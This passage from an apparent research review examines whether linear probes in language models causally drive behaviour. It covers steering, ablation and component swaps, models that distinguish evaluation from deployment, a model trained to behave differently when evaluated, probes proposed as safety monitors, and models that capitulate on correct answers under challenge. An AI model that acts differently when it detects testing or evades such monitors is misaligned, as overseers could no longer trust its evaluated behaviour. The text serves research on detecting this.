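| Judge whether it is under oversight | Discrimination score (−0.05 without steering) | 0.945 | −0.235 |

The learned direction had a significant effect on all three tasks, and the random vectors reproduced none of these effects. General ability fell slightly, by 3 points on a mathematics test and about 1 point on a general knowledge test, so the effects don't seem to come from broad damage to the model. The oversight result is hard to interpret. Nayan and colleagues say the steered model called every deployment prompt an evaluation, but a model that did so couldn't have a positive discrimination score under the definition they use for the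 conversations.

The contrast with random vectors is also weaker at a strength of −0.8. Without steering, the model labelled 78.7% of test conversations and 67.1% of real ones as evaluations, a gap of about 11.5 points. The learned vector cut that gap by 6.0 points and the random one by 5.3, and both changes were significant. The learned vector lowered both percentages, while the random one raised both. At this strength, then, the downward shift was specific to the learned vector, but the random vector also made the model worse at telling test conversations from real ones. Comparing a learned vector with many random ones, at both positive and negative strengths, would show how unusual its effect is.

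Steering at a single layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.017 in three other models. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the signal affects behaviour only under a stronger, distributed intervention. They may be right, and this might help explain why Nguyen and colleagues recovered so little with their probe's direction. But the single-layer and multi-layer results come from different models, so differences between the models could also explain the gap.

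### Removing the direction: a test of necessity

A large enough push can change behaviour even if the model normally makes no use of the direction. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. For a probe direction w, the edit is

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w,

which sets the component along w to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If the behaviour persists, the model did not need that component at that layer.

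*Decodability is Not Causality* applied this test to a probe for whether a statement is true. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, was told to answer "true" or "false" incorrectly, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers. The study also used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then removed 16 at a time. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe changed about 7% of answers, compared with about 1% for random features and 12% for features that ranked highly on both alignment and how sensitive the model's output was to them. The direction as a whole affected the answers, but the features most closely aligned with it did not have the most influence.

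In a run on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, and the model did not become more honest. *Decodability is Not Causality* interprets the features as supplying evidence for "true", so that removing them makes the model more likely to answer "false". Features that merely favoured the word "true" would produce the same pattern, so the ablation shows that the features influence the answer but not whether they do so by representing truth.

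Ablation can also give a null result because the model has a second copy of the information, because later layers rebuild what the edit removed, or because effects cancel. As the study removed more of the shared features, the fraction of answers that changed rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126 because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. If the component along w is normally far from zero, setting it to zero may disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the concept. Replacing it with its average value disturbs the model less.

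A proposal posted to an online forum would require an ablation test for probes used as safety monitors. The researcher removes the probe's direction at every token and counts it as causal only if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero on the expected side. The supporting experiments cover only two behaviours in four model families, and part of the procedure uses a cut-off chosen from the same data. The rule is sensible to try but is not yet an established standard.

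### Testing the pathway from text to behaviour

Neither steering nor ablation tests what an edit to the text normally does. A more direct test of the pathway claim swaps the component along w between the two versions of a prompt, as Emneby and colleagues did between two people. The researcher runs the edited prompt but resets the component along w to its original value:

h_edit − [(w·h_edit − w·h_orig) / ‖w‖²] w.

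The researcher first runs the edited prompt with the activations' component along the probe's direction taken from the original prompt. If the edit works through that direction, its effect on behaviour should disappear. The researcher then runs the original prompt with only that component taken from the edited one. If the direction is sufficient, the effect should appear.

In an invented example, an edit flips the probe's verdict and raises the refusal rate from 20% to 60%. Resetting the component along the probe's direction lowers the rate only to 52%, and transferring that component to the original prompt raises it only to 26%. The edit counts as concordant because both the verdict and the behaviour changed, but most of its effect did not need the probe's direction.

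The two prompts usually differ in length, so the swap has to use corresponding positions, such as the last token. Later layers can still get information about the edit from the other tokens. Even if resetting the component at the last token has no effect, the same direction may still carry the edit's effect elsewhere in the prompt.

### When behaviour changes and the probe does not

A model's answers can also change while a probe continues to classify accurately. Nayan and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether 400 prompts came from evaluation or deployment, then altered the wording in three ways. The model's accuracy fell from 57.5% on the original prompts to 33.8% on the worst of the altered versions. A logistic-regression probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all three versions. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the alterations destroyed the model's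 answer but not its internal representation.

The information remained available to a linear classifier, but the probe's verdicts may not have stayed the same. An alteration that moved every score towards "evaluation" by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged, even if every deployment prompt crossed the threshold.

The model's answers shifted toward "evaluation". In the worst case, accuracy rose by 5 points on evaluation prompts and fell by 52.5 points on deployment prompts, because the model called many more of the deployment prompts evaluations. Two of the alterations included a general statement that the model was being tested, which makes "evaluation" a reasonable answer. Showing that behaviour changed while the probe's verdict didn't would require the probe's flip rate at a fixed threshold. The result also depends on how the probe was fitted, since a probe based on the difference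 between averages stayed near chance.

Concordance covers only edits that flip the probe, so it can't detect edits that change the model's behaviour without flipping the probe. If a probe doesn't respond to such edits, a search guided by it could miss the edits that change behaviour most.

### Probes for context and probes for action

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked for a "capitulation direction" that would predict, before the second answer, whether the model was about to abandon a correct one. Within each question, they took the difference between the average last-token activations when the model switched and when it kept its answer. On the data used to fit it, this direction had an AUROC of 0.81 in an early Qwen sample and 0.71 in Llama.

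Most of that success came from overfitting. The early Qwen sample had 52 cases, while each activation had 1,536 entries, so it was easy to find a direction that separated them. When Aamir and Bin Adil tested the direction on questions it had not been fitted to, the best AUROC at any layer was 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. Shuffling the labels gave cut-offs for chance performance of 0.574 for Qwen and 0.581 for Llama. Both AUROCs were far below 0.70, the minimum they had set in advance for a usable direction.

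They ran no steering or ablation because their plan made those tests conditional on reaching 0.70. The null result therefore applies only to predicting the switch from one linear direction at the last token in two very small models. The models could still represent capitulation nonlinearly or elsewhere. The result also has no bearing on whether challenges change answers, which they often did. It does give good reason to distrust directions that researchers have checked only on the data used to fit them.

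The probe that detected a challenge perfectly targeted the situation, while the one that failed to predict a switch targeted the model's response to it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* deliberately separates these targets in a model trained to behave differently during evaluations. It splits the usual direction between evaluation and deployment into context probes, for how the model recognises the situation, and behaviour probes, for how it selects an action. Steering with a context probe made the model act more as it had learned to in evaluations, without a proportional increase in remarks about being evaluated.

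If a model already behaves differently in tests, the average difference between its test and deployment activations may encode both its recognition of the test and the action it takes. Steering along that difference could then change the behaviour through the action part alone, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the effect to recognition. An effect from steering with a context probe is better evidence that recognition matters, although training had built the link between recognition and behaviour into this model.

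The same study tried nine ways of constructing a steering direction for a much larger model, Kimi-K2.5. One of them raised and lowered awareness as intended, but it reduced harmful behaviour at every strength in both directions. If the harm depended mainly on awareness, raising and lowering awareness should have had opposite effects on it, so something else about the steering probably reduced the harm.

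### Why high concordance is not proof

Suppose edits flip the probe's verdict on 90 of 100 prompts, behaviour changes on 85 of those, and placebo edits do almost nothing. The edits clearly change behaviour, but each edit changes several features at once, so the probe and the model could be responding to different features.

*RATE* (2024) offers a partial remedy, designed for measuring how an attribute of a response affects a reward model's score. Rewriting a response to remove the attribute may also tidy its formatting, which affects the score. The method therefore compares two rewritten texts. For a response that has the attribute, the estimate is

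(score after removing the attribute and then restoring it) − (score after removing it).

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so side effects common to both rewrites cancel on average.

The same comparison would work for prompts, with a refusal rate in place of the reward. Suppose a model refuses 12% of test-like prompts, 25% of versions rewritten to look real, and 23% of those versions after they are rewritten to look like tests again. Comparing the original prompts with the first rewrites gives an effect of 13 points for looking real, but comparing the two sets of rewrites gives only 2, so most of the increase came from something the rewriter did both times.

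This correction doesn't remove side effects that reverse along with the concept. If making a prompt look real always turns a role-play into a request for advice, and making it look like a test always turns it back, the estimate still includes the effect of changing the task. In Xiong and colleagues' study of rewritten role-plays, this was the main suspected side effect. Separating it from the effect of realism would require realistic prompts that still ask for a character's line and test-like prompts that ask for advice.

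### How explicit the assumptions need to be

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone making a claim about a model's internals should state exactly what quantity it concerns, which interventions would measure it, and which other explanations the evidence leaves open. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question. Measuring a probe's accuracy answers a question about association. Changing activations or text and measuring the average effect answers one about intervention. Whether a particular prompt would have led to a refusal if only that prompt had been different is a counterfactual question, and answering it requires stronger assumptions about what stays fixed.

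Concordance measures the effect of replacing one text with another. Because it counts individual prompts, a result like "the concept changed the behaviour in 30 of 40 cases" can sound like 30 counterfactual findings, which makes it easy to place concordance too high on this ladder. Attributing the effect to the concept assumes that nothing else relevant changed, and attributing it to the probe's direction also assumes that the effect passed through that direction.

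Such overstatement seems to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the evidence supported. But they judged a claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that some of these verbs are just conventional in the field.

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from differences in behaviour and searches the activations for directions that must change to produce them, without a predefined concept or labels. The guarantee that it separates the concepts correctly depends on an explicit assumption that only a few need to change for the behaviour to change. The method recovered known causes in synthetic and partly synthetic data, and was also applied to refusals. The assumption could fail where many concepts change together,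 as they might in a complete rewrite of a prompt.

One practical reply to these demands is that a probe can be useful without any causal role. To rank edits for testing, it only has to place effective edits higher than chance would. In the invented search described earlier, choosing the highest-scoring of seven edits raised the rate of behaviour change from 2% to about 7%, even though concordance was only 8%. At 30 responses per edited prompt, finding one effective edit would take about 1,500 responses with random edits and about 430 with selected ones.

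Joshi and colleagues answer a broader version of this argument by saying that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the task's conditions. For ranking edits, this objection is weaker if researchers measure behaviour on every edit they report, because a bad ranking then mostly wastes responses. It is stronger when researchers search and find no edit that works. To conclude that no edit of a given kind affects the model, they must assume that the probe would have ranked an effective one highly, and they can test that assumption only by measuring behaviour on low-ranked edits.
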